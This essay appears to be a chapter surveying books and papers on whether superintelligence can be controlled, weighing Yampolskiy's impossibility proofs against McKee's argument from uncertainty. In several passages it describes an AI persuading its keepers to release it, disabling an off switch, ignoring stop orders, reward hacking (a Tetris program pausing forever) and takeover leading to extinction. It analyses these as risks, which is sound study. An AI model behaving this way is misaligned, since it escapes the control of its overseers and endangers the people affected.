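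Yampolskiy's earlier work on checking gives a reason for hope. If each checker misses an error one time in ten, and the checkers make their mistakes independently, adding one checker a year would cut the chance of missing the error tenfold every year, much faster than halving it. But people checking a superintelligence's work might all overlook the same thing. Neither he nor his critics can settle this by logic, because it depends on how quickly people learn to make such machines safer.

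In 2006 Yudkowsky described what a proof of impossibility would have to establish. It could show that an AI cannot keep modifying itself with a "bounded low cumulative failure probability", meaning that the total risk over all the modifications stays below some small limit, as it does when the risk halves every year. Showing that the risk is never exactly zero proves much less than that.

Yampolskiy is not entirely consistent about partial safety. He ends by saying that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, and that this is "a lot better than doing nothing". This implies that lowering the risk of extinction is worthwhile even if some risk remains.

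The calculation also concerns catastrophe, but people could lose control of AI without one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have an international duty to regulate AI, treats control and alignment as separate problems. Its worst case is a superintelligence that is both misaligned and out of control. If people lost control of an aligned one, it would still act in line with their goals, so alignment would serve as a failsafe. Yampolskiy, von Wendt and Ellen accept part of this in *Limits to the controllability of AGI*, a summary of Yampolskiy's article, where they write that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk". Yampolskiy can fairly answer that people who had lost control could not correct an alignment that turned out to be slightly wrong.

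### Is "Disobey!" really an order?

Yampolskiy's paradox of the order "Disobey!" also applies to his own example of a controllable machine. He describes a fixed tic-tac-toe program as "in every sense fully controllable", but it can't carry out that order any more than a superintelligence can. Perhaps the program counts as controlled because it has no way to receive the order. In that case, engineers could give a more powerful machine a similarly short list of commands, such as "stop", "pause" and "undo". If failing to follow the order does make a machine uncontrolled, then the tic-tac-toe program is uncontrolled too, and being uncontrolled in this sense is no cause for alarm.

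We can think of an order as dividing everything a machine might do into actions that comply and actions that don't. "Stop the car" puts braking in the first group and accelerating in the second. "Draw a four-sided triangle" puts every action in the second. "Disobey!" has the grammar of an order but doesn't specify what to do, because it doesn't divide the actions at all. An action would comply with it exactly when it didn't comply, and no division of actions can meet that condition.

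In a footnote, Yampolskiy offers "disobey my orders" as a longer version. Someone can obey this order if it refers only to other orders. If a mother says it to her child, he could comply by leaving his coat on the floor the next time she tells him to pick it up.

Safety depends on how the machine behaves when it gets an order that makes no sense. A car told "Disobey!" could carry on to its destination and ask the passenger what she meant. A car that treated the order as permission to ignore the brake pedal would be dangerous, but the paradox doesn't show that every design must have this fault.

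A reader who commented on the summary by Yampolskiy and colleagues agreed that controlling superintelligence is a severe problem but complained that the arguments were about "grossly non-central semantics", meaning odd uses of the words rather than what people normally care about. The reader also objected to extending the conclusion from the two extremes, explicit and delegated control, to everything in between. Problems at both extremes don't rule out a workable mixture, just as a bath can be comfortable even though water from either tap alone would be freezing or scalding.

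Yampolskiy's best reply is that the paradox is an extreme case of an ordinary problem. He also objects to explicit control because real orders conflict and human language is ambiguous. Suppose a hospital's managers tell an AI never to exceed the drug budget, and its doctors tell it never to let a patient go without an essential medicine. Both orders are reasonable, and the AI can follow both until the price of insulin doubles and it has to break one. If nobody has said which order takes priority, the AI decides, and the managers and doctors have lost some control over an important decision.

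Hospitals staffed by people also face conflicting rules, and they deal with them by giving some rules priority over others. A superintelligence would face many more such conflicts, including ones nobody had foreseen, so priorities written in advance would cover a smaller share of them. This practical worry about incomplete instructions doesn't depend on a paradox. Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher who gave feedback on the summary, thought it highlighted some of the article's weakest parts and undersold the survey of impossibility results from other fields.

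### Every program or one program?

The result in that survey that deals most directly with AI comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021). *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* uses the halting problem to prove that no checker can sort every harmful program from every harmless one. The Max Planck Society's press release gave the result a much broader headline, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, although its text says more carefully that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would do harm.

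The first version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) argued that containment was impossible in principle. By 2021 the researchers had narrowed this claim to "total containment" and added a paragraph on approximate methods. That paragraph concludes that in the best case people would have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This is very different from having no control, but whether it is good enough depends on how the errors add up over the years.

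Their definition of containment is also demanding. A superintelligence is containable if some strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise", so a strategy that also blocks harmless actions doesn't count. The theorem doesn't rule out a more cautious checker that approves a program only after finding a proof that it is harmless. Such a checker would never approve a harmful program, as long as its proofs were right, but it would refuse some harmless ones. In practice, it might refuse every program clever enough to be worth running.

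Russell points out that engineers get to choose the program. Alfonseca and colleagues answer this better than Yampolskiy does with his estimate of how few researchers work on safety. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, like a general-purpose computer, and would receive input as complex as the state of the world. Even if engineers chose one such machine, no checker could correctly tell, for every possible input, whether it would do harm.

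Engineers can get round this by limiting what a machine does with its results. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on such a limit in their own proof. One step runs an arbitrary program without predicting what it will do, and they say it can't harm anyone because it is isolated from the outside world. In the same way, a greenhouse owner could let an AI calculate anything but connect it only to a heater that keeps the temperature between 15 and 25 degrees. The temperature would stay in that range even if no one could predict the AI's calculations.

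Alfonseca and colleagues point out that completely isolating a superintelligence would also mean giving up its benefits. If it could talk to people, it might persuade them to let it out, and they cite an experiment by Yudkowsky as evidence that even a machine that only answers questions could manipulate its keepers. They also mention Yampolskiy's stricter 2012 proposal, in which the AI could answer only yes or no. Each restriction makes the machine safer but less useful, so the real limit is on how much useful work people can get from a machine while keeping it within bounds they can check.

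### Small programs and the busy beaver

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that it works for some safety-critical software, such as train scheduling, but think it can't help with superintelligence. They say the techniques apply only to highly restricted classes of programs, while a superintelligence would have powerful sensors, take the whole state of the world as its input, and be written in a programming language that can express any computation.

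The point about the language is weak, because a language that allows unverifiable programs also allows simple ones, such as tic-tac-toe. The point about input is stronger, because a train scheduler deals with a known set of tracks and signals, while a machine that managed an epidemic would have to deal with viruses, rumours and elections.

The paper uses the busy beaver to illustrate how hard checking can be. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping. Size is measured in states, roughly the program's lines of instructions. No general method can identify the busy beavers of every size. The best five-state program known at the time of writing was 32 years old when the paper appeared. It writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 rivals had resisted analysis. The best six-state program the paper reports runs for more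 than 10^36,534 steps.

In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case, with a computer-checked proof that no program of that size beats the known record. The general problem is still unsolvable, but that didn't stop people from answering the question for this one size by studying the programs that remained. It took decades, though, for programs with only five states, and modern AI systems are far larger. But an AI system, unlike a busy beaver, needn't be as baffling as its size allows, because its makers could try to keep it easy to check.

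### Can engineers build an AI that comes with a proof?

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, start from the same kind of impossibility result but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They agree that no general test can tell whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose building AI only from a finite set of operations that engineers have proved to be aligned, rather than testing finished models. Alignment would then come from the architecture, and people would never need to judge an arbitrary system, just as an electrician who uses only approved parts and wiring plans needn't work out whether every possible circuit is safe.

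Melo and colleagues also want a guarantee that the AI always stops after a finite number of steps. With a fixed limit, the halting problem no longer arises, because we can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. That is easy for a million steps, but a powerful AI might need a limit far too large to check this way.

A proof of safety needs a precise definition of "safe" and a good enough description of the world the machine will act in. Suppose an AI runs a town's water supply. Engineers might be able to prove that it never adds more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre. But they have no formula for "does not harm the people of the town", who could also suffer if it let a pipe burst or raised the price of water beyond what they could afford. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their proof by representing harm as a single labelled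 instruction in a program. Melo and colleagues treat finding a function that captures human values as a separate problem.

Yampolskiy makes much the same point when he quotes a warning that a program "proven correct" may still not do what its makers intend. In the interview set out in *Why They Disagree*, he adds that a self-modifying system could store parts of its code outside itself, where a proof about the original program no longer applies. Engineers could forbid it to run any new code without a new proof, but they would have to make sure it couldn't get round the rule, for instance by having another computer run the code.

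The proposal also fits today's leading systems poorly, because companies train large neural networks instead of assembling them from proven parts. Melo and colleagues describe how people might build provably aligned AI, but nobody has built a superintelligence this way. Still, the proposal shows that "no test works on every AI" doesn't imply "no safe AI is possible" without a further argument.

More recent impossibility papers leave the same gap. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that for any checker of a certain kind, there is some truth it will not confirm, whatever prompt it receives. It extends the result to systems that can read only a limited amount of text at once, and notes that AI may still prove things unknown to humanity. But a checker that misses some truths matters for safety only if people need one of those truths. A building inspector, for example, can check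 whether a fire door opens without being able to settle an open problem in number theory.

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) argues from Gödel's theorem that no finite hierarchy of control can guarantee "full predictability or alignment". But Gödel's theorem is about which statements a formal system can prove, and applying it to what a machine will do in the world requires further argument. The greenhouse computer could be powerful enough to express statements it cannot prove and still be unable to overheat the tomatoes.

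*Neurodivergent Influenceability* also proposes a different remedy from Yampolskiy's. Because it argues that misalignment is inevitable, it recommends having many different AI systems, so that misaligned but friendly ones can compete with hostile ones and perhaps neutralise them. Yampolskiy thinks several AIs are harder to make safe than one. People who agree that perfect alignment is impossible can therefore still disagree about whether to build many such systems or none.

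### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy places the burden of proof on anyone who says people can control superintelligence. The publisher's announcement of his book, reprinted as Taylor & Francis Group's *Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2024), says there is no current evidence that people can control AI safely.

As a rule about who may build what, this is reasonable. A company has to show that a new medicine is safe enough before selling it. But if a regulator refuses a licence because the company ran no trials, the refusal doesn't show that the medicine can't be safe. Yampolskiy makes a similar inference when he treats the absence of a proof that control is possible as support for his claim that it is impossible. Regulators also approve medicines based on trials that leave some doubt, so even a strict burden of proof doesn't have to demand certainty.

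The claim that no safe design exists is itself hard to prove. Near the beginning of his article, Yampolskiy quotes a long passage in which Yudkowsky argues that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone has thought of or ever will, so "a single counterexample" would refute it. Yudkowsky notes that people once called flying machines and trips to the Moon impossible. The claim would also have to cover every possible kind of mind, including human minds, and he points out that some humans are nice and wish they were nicer.

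When Yudkowsky wrote this, he thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but nobody would solve it in time than that it was impossible. Both outcomes would be equally deadly, but arguing for the first doesn't require a proof of impossibility.

Critics can refute Yampolskiy's proof without proving that AI can be controlled, although he says they can definitively disprove his findings only by proving mathematically that AI safety is possible at least in theory. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years later Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Heawood reopened the question without producing a map that needed five colours, and in 1976 mathematicians proved that Kempe's conclusion was right. A flaw in Yampolskiy's proof would likewise leave open the possibility that superintelligence is uncontrollable.

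Yampolskiy quotes good advice from Lipton on how to use impossibility proofs. When someone proves that no method of kind X can solve a problem, Lipton recommends looking carefully at methods outside X. He complains that people who give such proofs "often are not very careful about X". In Yampolskiy's case, X includes a machine that must follow every order, a checker that must be right about every program, and human overseers who must be at least as intelligent as whatever they oversee.

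The requirement about intelligence leads Yampolskiy to an infinite regress, in which every controller needs a controller of its own. But checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Someone who couldn't solve a hard sudoku in a week can check a completed one in a minute by looking for repeated numbers. When answers are this easy to check, a less intelligent overseer can catch a more intelligent machine's mistakes. Many important answers are harder to check. For example, there may be no quick way to tell whether a superintelligence's proposed economic policy will cause a famine in twenty years. The regress is a real danger for tasks whose answers are hard to check, and it is harder to say how many of the decisions people hand over will be of that kind.

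Yampolskiy also argues that safe designs would be a tiny minority of the enormous number of possible minds, so the chance of getting one by luck on the first attempt is practically nothing. Nearly all ways of arranging steel and concrete would fail to make a bridge, too, but engineers don't choose one at random. The argument works only if AI developers choose designs almost at random. Yampolskiy does predict this, saying that the first AGI will be more or less a random draw from the designs that are easiest to make, but this is again a claim about what developers will do.

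### The case without a proof

The argument is more convincing as a claim about risk than as a theorem. To stay safe with superintelligence, people would have to find a safe design, make sure that nobody built an unsafe one, and keep safe systems from becoming dangerous as they learned and changed. If each of these had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of managing all three would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, leaving a 27% risk of failure that few people would accept.

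Mistakes also do more harm as machines become more capable. A badly designed program that recommends films wastes an evening. The same carelessness in a machine that runs the electricity supply could kill thousands of people, and if a machine could resist correction, nobody might get the chance to learn from the mistake. Safety researchers keep discovering new problems and disagree about how hard the whole task is. None of this shows that control is impossible, but it is a reason to take that possibility seriously before relying for decades on the assumption that somebody will find a solution.

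This version's weaknesses are easier to see. The 90% figures are invented, and the three conditions may well affect one another, since a cheap and safe design would make it easier to persuade developers not to use unsafe ones. Some failures might be small enough to repair. But critics can use evidence to argue about each condition, and a treaty or a better way of monitoring AI would change the estimate.

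It also changes what a developer would have to show before building a machine. If no safe design exists, as Yampolskiy concludes, no evidence from a developer could be enough. If the argument is about risk, a developer could try to show that the total danger from a particular design stays below a stated limit, and everyone else could decide whether that limit was low enough.

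## How does Darren McKee argue from uncertainty?

Darren McKee argues that nobody knows whether people can control superintelligence, and that this uncertainty is reason enough to act. He doesn't try to prove that control is impossible. McKee (2023), in *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk*, argues that AI is rapidly becoming more capable and that people may be unable to fully align or control advanced systems, which creates a risk. Because so much is uncertain, he thinks it is prudent to start work now on developing AI safely.

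To answer McKee, a critic would have to show either that the risk is too small to worry about or that the downsides of acting now outweigh the benefits.

The title of *Uncontrollable* sounds more certain than the book's argument. In Clearer Thinking's *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023), McKee says he could have added a question mark to the title but wanted to convey how serious the problem is. He points out that the subtitle refers to a threat, not a likelihood. Replying to a comment on his announcement, he calls the text "more nuanced and cautious" than the cover, which he made alarming because the heads of leading AI companies believe their own product could lead to extinction.

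The three parts of McKee's book cover what intelligence is and how AI works, why advanced AI could be dangerous, and what governments and ordinary readers can do.

### Baking cookies

McKee introduces most of his ideas through something nearly every reader has done, and he uses baking to explain intelligence. He says that no other living thing has ever baked cookies, a line that The Charlatan, a student newspaper, quotes at the top of its review. Even baking depends on people having worked out how to grow wheat, refine sugar and build an oven that holds a steady heat. Intelligence lets people rearrange the world to suit themselves, and a machine with a little more of it might find arrangements that people haven't thought of. McKee's example of an unexpected discovery is that Wi-Fi signals can reveal where people are in a room.

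He also asks readers to compare themselves with their four-year-old selves. A small child can't imagine most of what an adult can do, so in a sense the adult is a superintelligence compared with the child.

Even experts are bad at foreseeing large changes. In 1901 one of the Wright brothers thought that powered flight was fifty years away, but the brothers flew in 1903. *The Economist*'s guide to 2020, on sale at the end of 2019, didn't mention a pandemic. McKee concludes that being unable to imagine something is a poor reason to think it won't happen.

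McKee picked examples in which technology arrived sooner than expected, though. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Together, such cases support McKee's claim that technology forecasts are unreliable, but they don't show that superintelligence will come sooner than people expect.

### Ten years, or perhaps thirty

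McKee uses weaker definitions of superintelligence than most writers. Early in the book, McKee describes it as AI "more intelligent than most of us", and later as AI that "can complete any intellectual task at an expert human level or above". A system could meet the later definition by matching good cardiologists, good tax lawyers and every other kind of expert, without surpassing any of them in their own field. It would still be very powerful, since no person is an expert in everything and a company could run thousands of copies. But a good cardiologist could check its cardiology, and would find it much harder to check the work of a machine that far exceeded everyone. The weaker definition makes it more plausible that superintelligence will arrive early, but less obvious that people would lose control of it.

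At the start of the book, McKee expects superintelligence in ten years. After giving the expert-level definition, he says that it might take ten years or thirty, so it would arrive between about 2033 and 2053. He gives timelines and risk a chapter each because people often agree about one but not the other. Someone might expect very capable AI within five years and see no danger in it, while someone else might think it terribly dangerous but a century away.

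McKee argues that people should start preparing for superintelligence now, even without knowing when it will arrive. Governments are slow, and he thinks the world usually takes years or decades to organise itself against a problem, so even a danger twenty years away needs attention now. Suppose preparing takes 15 years. If superintelligence is ten years away, people are already five years late, but if it is thirty years away, they could wait another 15 and still be ready. Since nobody knows which is true, it is safer to start early and risk wasting some effort than to start late and lose time that can't be recovered.

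This argument is stronger for some preparations than for others. Training safety researchers or hiring inspectors is useful no matter when advanced AI arrives, but detailed rules written now may not fit systems that nobody has designed yet.

### Ordering pizza and tidying up

To explain alignment, McKee imagines four people ordering a pizza who want different toppings and haven't agreed on where to order. Even if an AI did exactly what it was told, people would still have to decide whose instructions it should follow. McKee remarks that nobody elected the heads of OpenAI or Google DeepMind to decide the fate of the world. He therefore treats concentrated power, which is Lovely's main worry, as one of several alignment problems, and he thinks it would remain even if engineers solved the technical problem.

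McKee explains the technical problem with another household example. Guests are coming and you don't have time to finish cleaning, so you stuff the mess into a closet. The room looks tidy but isn't. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was for. McKee's example from AI is a program that had to avoid losing at Tetris and paused the game forever. He says people tend not to expect anything so silly from a machine, but pausing was within the rules.

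### How much control do you have over your phone?

McKee uses the smartphone as his example of control. You seem to have a lot of control over your phone, since you picked it, paid for it and decide when to look at it. But McKee points out that going without one would mean giving up a lot, and that you can't really have one without accepting the user agreements or use it without connecting to the internet. Nobody forced the phone on you. You gave up a little freedom each time because you got something useful in return.

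He expects people to lose control of AI in much the same way. At first they won't want to restrain it, because they like what it does, and companies will earn a great deal by adding it to office software, government systems and weapons. Then other things will change to fit it. A hospital might use AI to plan shifts, order drugs and read scans, and five years later the staff who used to do this by hand might have left. If the system then started to order the wrong drugs, the managers could still shut it down, but they would be tempted to wait because a shutdown would harm patients that same night.

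McKee compares AI with the internet to answer the objection that people could switch off a dangerous system. The internet has no off switch. Countries and companies would have to agree in advance on when to use one, and then act quickly. A switch would also be an ideal target for terrorists, which is a reason not to build one. An advanced AI model might likewise run on servers in many countries, including some whose governments did not want to help shut it down.

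Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, pointed out that the comparison breaks down because the internet isn't trying to do anything, whereas an AI agent might have a reason to get round the people in charge of it. McKee agreed and said that this was a reason to be more worried. But it also means that the phone and the internet support only half of his case, by explaining how people come to depend on a technology so heavily that they won't give it up. People also depend on the electricity grid in this way, which is tolerable because the grid does the same thing every day and doesn't pursue goals. To show that depending on AI is dangerous, McKee needs the separate claim that AI systems might act against their users.

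### A one-in-ten chance

McKee compares the risk from superintelligence to the risk of food poisoning. Most people throw out chicken that smells odd without waiting for proof that it would make them ill, because a wasted dinner is a much smaller loss than a night of vomiting. With superintelligence, the possible loss is far greater. In a chapter called "Artificial Superintelligence Is A Risk To Humanity", which The Charlatan quotes, McKee gives a 10% chance of human extinction from advanced AI. McKee also asks whether you would use a phone that had a 10% chance of blowing your head off.

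The figure appears to come from a 2022 survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. McKee told Clearer Thinking that the signals he used included her surveys, the views of leading researchers and the forecasting website Metaculus, and that none of them was definitive. The survey team wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences and received 738 responses. Of the respondents, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run result of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", a result that *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, also reports.

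The survey found that nearly half of those who answered put the risk at 10% or higher, not that experts in general put it at 10%. Only 17% of the people contacted answered, so the 48% are at most about 350 researchers, or 8% of those contacted. Those who didn't answer may have been less worried, or just busy.

The answers also varied with the wording. Respondents who were asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power gave a median of 5%. A different group was asked how likely this was to happen because people failed to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though one cause can't be more likely than all causes combined. The use of separate groups may explain the inconsistency, but the result suggests that the numbers are rough impressions rather than calculations. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas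 Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the group's next survey because he thought many questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already believed in existential risk.

People also interpret a number like this differently. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can mean enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented in an AI laboratory, while in ordinary life almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. McKee's exploding phone example mixes these two meanings. Engineers could test ten thousand phones and count the explosions, but nobody can measure the risk of extinction through repeated trials.

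### Is uncertainty a reason to act?

Most of McKee's argument does not depend on the 10% estimate. Suppose a safety policy removes one hundredth of the risk of extinction. If the risk is 10%, the policy lowers it to 9.9%, which saves eight million lives on average, given that about eight billion people are alive. If the risk is only 0.1%, the same policy still saves 80,000 lives on average. Readers who think the survey respondents overestimated the risk a hundredfold could still support a cheap policy.

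But suppose the policy also delays by one year an AI-designed treatment that would save a million people a year. The policy is then worth having if the risk is 10% but not if it is 0.1%, and it breaks even at 1.25%. When a safety policy also does harm, uncertainty alone isn't enough to decide whether to adopt it, and the decision requires an argument about how large the risk is. Some policies might even increase the risk, for instance by driving development to a country that takes fewer precautions.

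McKee's other main argument is that nobody can be neutral. Someone who says they don't know enough to take sides, and so does nothing, behaves just like someone who is sure there is no problem. Greenberg objected that people have limited attention and sensibly do nothing about most things. McKee accepted this and said he didn't want to condemn anyone.

The argument is stronger when applied to governments. Government inaction favours AI developers only because they don't need permission, whereas it favours caution with medicines, which need approval before sale. McKee is right that a government can't avoid choosing one of these arrangements, but that isn't a reason to prefer either.

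McKee also finds hope in uncertainty, which he says "cuts both ways". Nobody has solved these problems, but that doesn't make them unsolvable. He sees the danger as three things that have to go wrong together: an AI doesn't do what people want, they can't stop it, and it all happens too fast for them to respond. Fixing any one of these would make the others less pressing. If each had an independent 50% chance of going wrong, the chance of all three going wrong would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

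For McKee, a single success may be enough to prevent disaster, so each added condition makes disaster less likely. In Yampolskiy's argument, recast as a claim about risk, added conditions have the opposite effect, because people need several successes and a single failure is fatal. McKee is right if the safeguards are separate, as when a working off switch makes up for a badly aligned machine. But a superintelligence with the wrong goals might disable the switch, in which case alignment and control would fail together.

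### What McKee wants from an introduction

In September 2025 McKee reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED), the bestseller by Yudkowsky and Soares, and explained what he thinks a book for beginners has to do. He had hoped the bestseller would replace his own book, *Uncontrollable*, as the one to give to a curious friend, but he decided that *Uncontrollable* was still the better introduction. He admits to a possible conflict of interest in the review. He had already called himself "inherently conflicted" in a comment on Buck's (2025) review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. Buck had written that he knew of nothing half as good for laypeople, and when McKee asked, Buck said he hadn't read *Uncontrollable*.

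McKee's main complaint is that the bestseller is too short for what it claims. Its audiobook runs a little over six hours, compared with more than ten for *Uncontrollable*. He thinks a book whose title says everyone will die needs a great deal of argument, and should answer the usual objections in its own pages instead of sending readers to a website. He also thinks parables about aliens, and explanations that assume some knowledge of evolution, lose readers with no background in science. He would begin with everyday examples such as food, phones and untidy rooms.

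McKee wanted the AI takeover story in the bestseller to start from real events and branch into a range of plausible outcomes, because too many people already think of AI risk as science fiction. His own book, *Uncontrollable*, has no such scenario, and he had been hoping for one he could recommend. By his own standard, this is a gap in his book, and his most detailed critic found a similar one.

### Would an AI refuse to let a surgeon operate?

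That critic is Peter McCluskey, who reviewed *Uncontrollable* on his blog in January 2025. He ranks it well above every other introduction to AI risk for beginners and estimates that the faults he lists make it only about 10% less valuable than an ideal book. Most of these faults concern overconfidence.

McKee explains misalignment mainly through the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The First Law says that a robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm by doing nothing. McKee calls the laws "not even remotely viable" because simple rules fail in complicated situations. For example, he asks whether an AI that obeyed them could perform surgery, since a surgeon has to injure a patient to remove a tumour.

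McCluskey thinks the surgery example is out of date. A few years earlier, he too had worried that engineers would have to give AI its rules before it was clever enough to understand them. But he says that by 2025 AI systems understood the laws better than 90% of people, while engineers could still change the systems' goals, at least partly. In *jdp reviews iabied*, the online reviewer jdp goes further, arguing that there is now a reasonable strategy for getting a machine to represent human value judgements well and act on them.

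McCluskey is right that a chatbot can easily explain why cutting out a tumour isn't the kind of harm Asimov meant. But a system can understand a rule without being disposed to follow it. A fraudster, for example, needs to understand honesty. McKee's tidy-room example still holds, because the person who fills the closet knows that the room isn't clean. McCluskey also sees the gap between understanding a rule and following it. He has some doubt about how thoroughly engineers can turn a system that predicts text into one that obeys the Three Laws, and about whether companies will take enough care over conflicting rules.

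He also gives McKee a better example than surgery. An AI that understood the First Law perfectly would notice that cancer and depression constantly harm people, and that doing nothing would allow this harm. It would therefore move most of the world's resources from beer, skiing and fancy churches to medical research. Until it had prevented all the harm it could, it wouldn't have to obey orders to stop, because the First Law comes before the Second. Common sense about the meaning of the words doesn't help here, because the rule itself requires something that few people would choose.

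McCluskey tried the idea on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. When he asked about the First Law in general terms, it predicted that future AI systems would behave much as an average person would under that law. After he pressed it with examples such as curing cancer, it agreed that harm reduction might take well over 90% of rich countries' income. He wondered whether it was just telling him what he wanted to hear. One conversation is weak evidence, but people can't yet rely on a system to apply a rule if its reading of the rule changes under pressure from the user.

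### From misalignment to extinction

McCluskey also objects that McKee "doesn't quite explain how misalignment implies extinction". From McKee's analysis alone, McCluskey would have expected a large risk that people end up safe but live mediocre lives, like the pampered passengers in the film *WALL-E*, and he would have been puzzled that so many experts talk about extinction.

Asterisk's *More Was Possible* summarises the standard way of filling the gap. Whatever values people try to give a superintelligence, it ends up with different and very strange ones, and keeping people alive is not the most efficient way to satisfy them. It could kill people without hating them, because it had another use for the materials they need or are made of. *Facing ai extinction* (2023) argues that AI could drive people to extinction as people did many animals, by outcompeting them for resources. AI would displace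 people first in the economy and then, through manipulation, in politics. The paper doubts that people would stay in charge of their tools, because many would use a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich even if it had a 1% chance of escaping.

Both accounts explain how extinction could follow, but neither shows that it would. People have wiped out many species, but they also keep pets and pay for nature reserves. Buck doubts that a misaligned superintelligence would necessarily kill everyone when it took over. He adds that a vastly superior machine might take what it wanted without killing many people, whereas one only just strong enough to win might have to kill them even if it would rather not. An AI that only met McKee's weaker definition, expert level in every field, would be the second kind. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board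 in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment, but in a passage that Axios quotes, even he wrote only that "most people could die".

How much the gap matters depends on what McKee is trying to show. His case for acting doesn't require extinction. It would also be an existential catastrophe, in the usual sense of humanity permanently losing most of its prospects, if people lived on forever as the comfortable pets of a machine they couldn't overrule. McKee also told Writers N Authors that harm could come from accidents and bad actors as well as from systems seeking power. Somebody who used AI to make a biological weapon could kill enormous numbers of people even if the AI weren't misaligned.

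The missing step weakens the 10% figure and the exploding phone example, which are both about death. Readers who don't see how an AI that misunderstands its orders ends up killing everyone have to take the number on trust. McCluskey is fairly relaxed about this. He calls the topic tricky and thinks few near-term decisions depend on whether AI would treat us like pets or as humans treated Neanderthals. But people would surely give up more to avoid the Neanderthals' fate, so the answer affects how burdensome a safety policy they should accept. The book led McCluskey to lower his probability of human extinction this century from 15% to 12% and raise his probability of a safe but disappointing future to 10%.

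### A moonshot made of modest policies

In the last part of the book, McKee calls for a moonshot programme to "develop safe, advanced AI in this decade". Governments would spend much more on alignment and related research. By his count, safety researchers are outnumbered 100 to 1. Governments would also make AI companies liable for the harm their systems cause and require them to label content made by AI. He also wants independent audits of powerful models and better records of who owns the computer chips needed to build them. Readers can donate or volunteer, but he thinks they will achieve most by pressing their political representatives.

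One of McKee's proposals, which follows directly from his argument about uncertainty, would require a company to write down, before training a new model, what it expects the model to be able to do. If a model with five times the computing power turns out roughly as predicted, the company has some claim to understand its product. If the prediction is badly wrong, regulators should give the company less freedom to build the next model. Greenberg worried that abilities might jump suddenly and that tests that had worked on earlier models would miss the change. Accurate predictions about earlier models would be little help when such a jump came, but repeated errors would at least be a warning.

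McCluskey thinks the policies don't live up to the word "moonshot". They remind him more of present-day NASA than of the NASA of the 1960s, and he describes them as ways to make people think 10% more carefully before mostly carrying on as they are. Labels would catch amateur fakes, but a misaligned superintelligence or a professional disinformation agency would ignore the law. He regards liability as one of the safer proposals, but if it slowed American companies a lot, the most powerful AI might come from countries with weaker courts. Nobody can sue after an extinction, so liability would have to work earlier, by making companies pay for small accidents and so giving them a reason to prevent large ones.

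Research funding fits the moonshot comparison best, but McCluskey sees a difference there as well. The Apollo programme hired rocket scientists who had already shown that they could build rockets. Many people consider themselves experts on AI safety, but they disagree about which methods are promising, and McKee has no plan for deciding whom to trust. More money might just produce more proposals that nobody can evaluate. McCluskey says he wishes he could call this a serious flaw in the book, but he thinks it describes the leading safety plans fairly accurately.

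Greg Colbourn, who liked the book enough to give away copies, was disappointed by the ending for a different reason. McKee discusses many policies but never says that people should stop building AGI. Colbourn wants a global moratorium because he doubts that researchers will solve alignment in the time left. McKee's own example seems to support Colbourn's position, since you wouldn't buy a phone that had a 10% chance of killing you, even if it came with a warning label and the right to sue the manufacturer.

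McKee deliberately left out a moratorium. He explains in an online comment that he thought it strategically better to argue for something desirable, safe AI innovation, than for stopping everything. His review of the bestseller criticizes the kind of proposal he wanted to avoid. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose monitoring all clusters larger than eight of the best chips of 2024. McKee found this almost laughable, since companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, and he complained that the book never explains how to get governments, companies and billionaires to accept it. He would rather offer five or ten more palatable proposals and win allies with each.

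McKee may be right about what persuades people, but he offers no evidence for it, and he says both approaches will probably fail. A popular policy also won't help if it is too weak for the danger. He does point to international agreements that partly worked, such as those on landmines, nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, and he cites the bans on human cloning as proof that countries can stop a technology altogether.

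McKee and Colbourn may disagree less in practice than they seem to. Colbourn concedes that strict liability and safety tests, if governments fully enforced them, could amount to a moratorium. McKee accepts that strong enough requirements for safe innovation might slow or restrict development. If a government let companies train more powerful models only after showing that those models would be safe, and no company could do so, development would stop even without an explicit ban.

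## How do James Barrat and Garrison Lovely argue from reporting?

James Barrat and Garrison Lovely argue from interviews, company statements, job figures and news. Barrat says companies are building AI they won't be able to control. Lovely agrees, but he objects just as strongly that nobody asked the public whether it wanted this AI built.

Barrat spends the first five of his thirteen chapters mostly on today's AI and its failings. The next three are about the intelligence explosion, and the ninth is about alignment.

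### What goes wrong today

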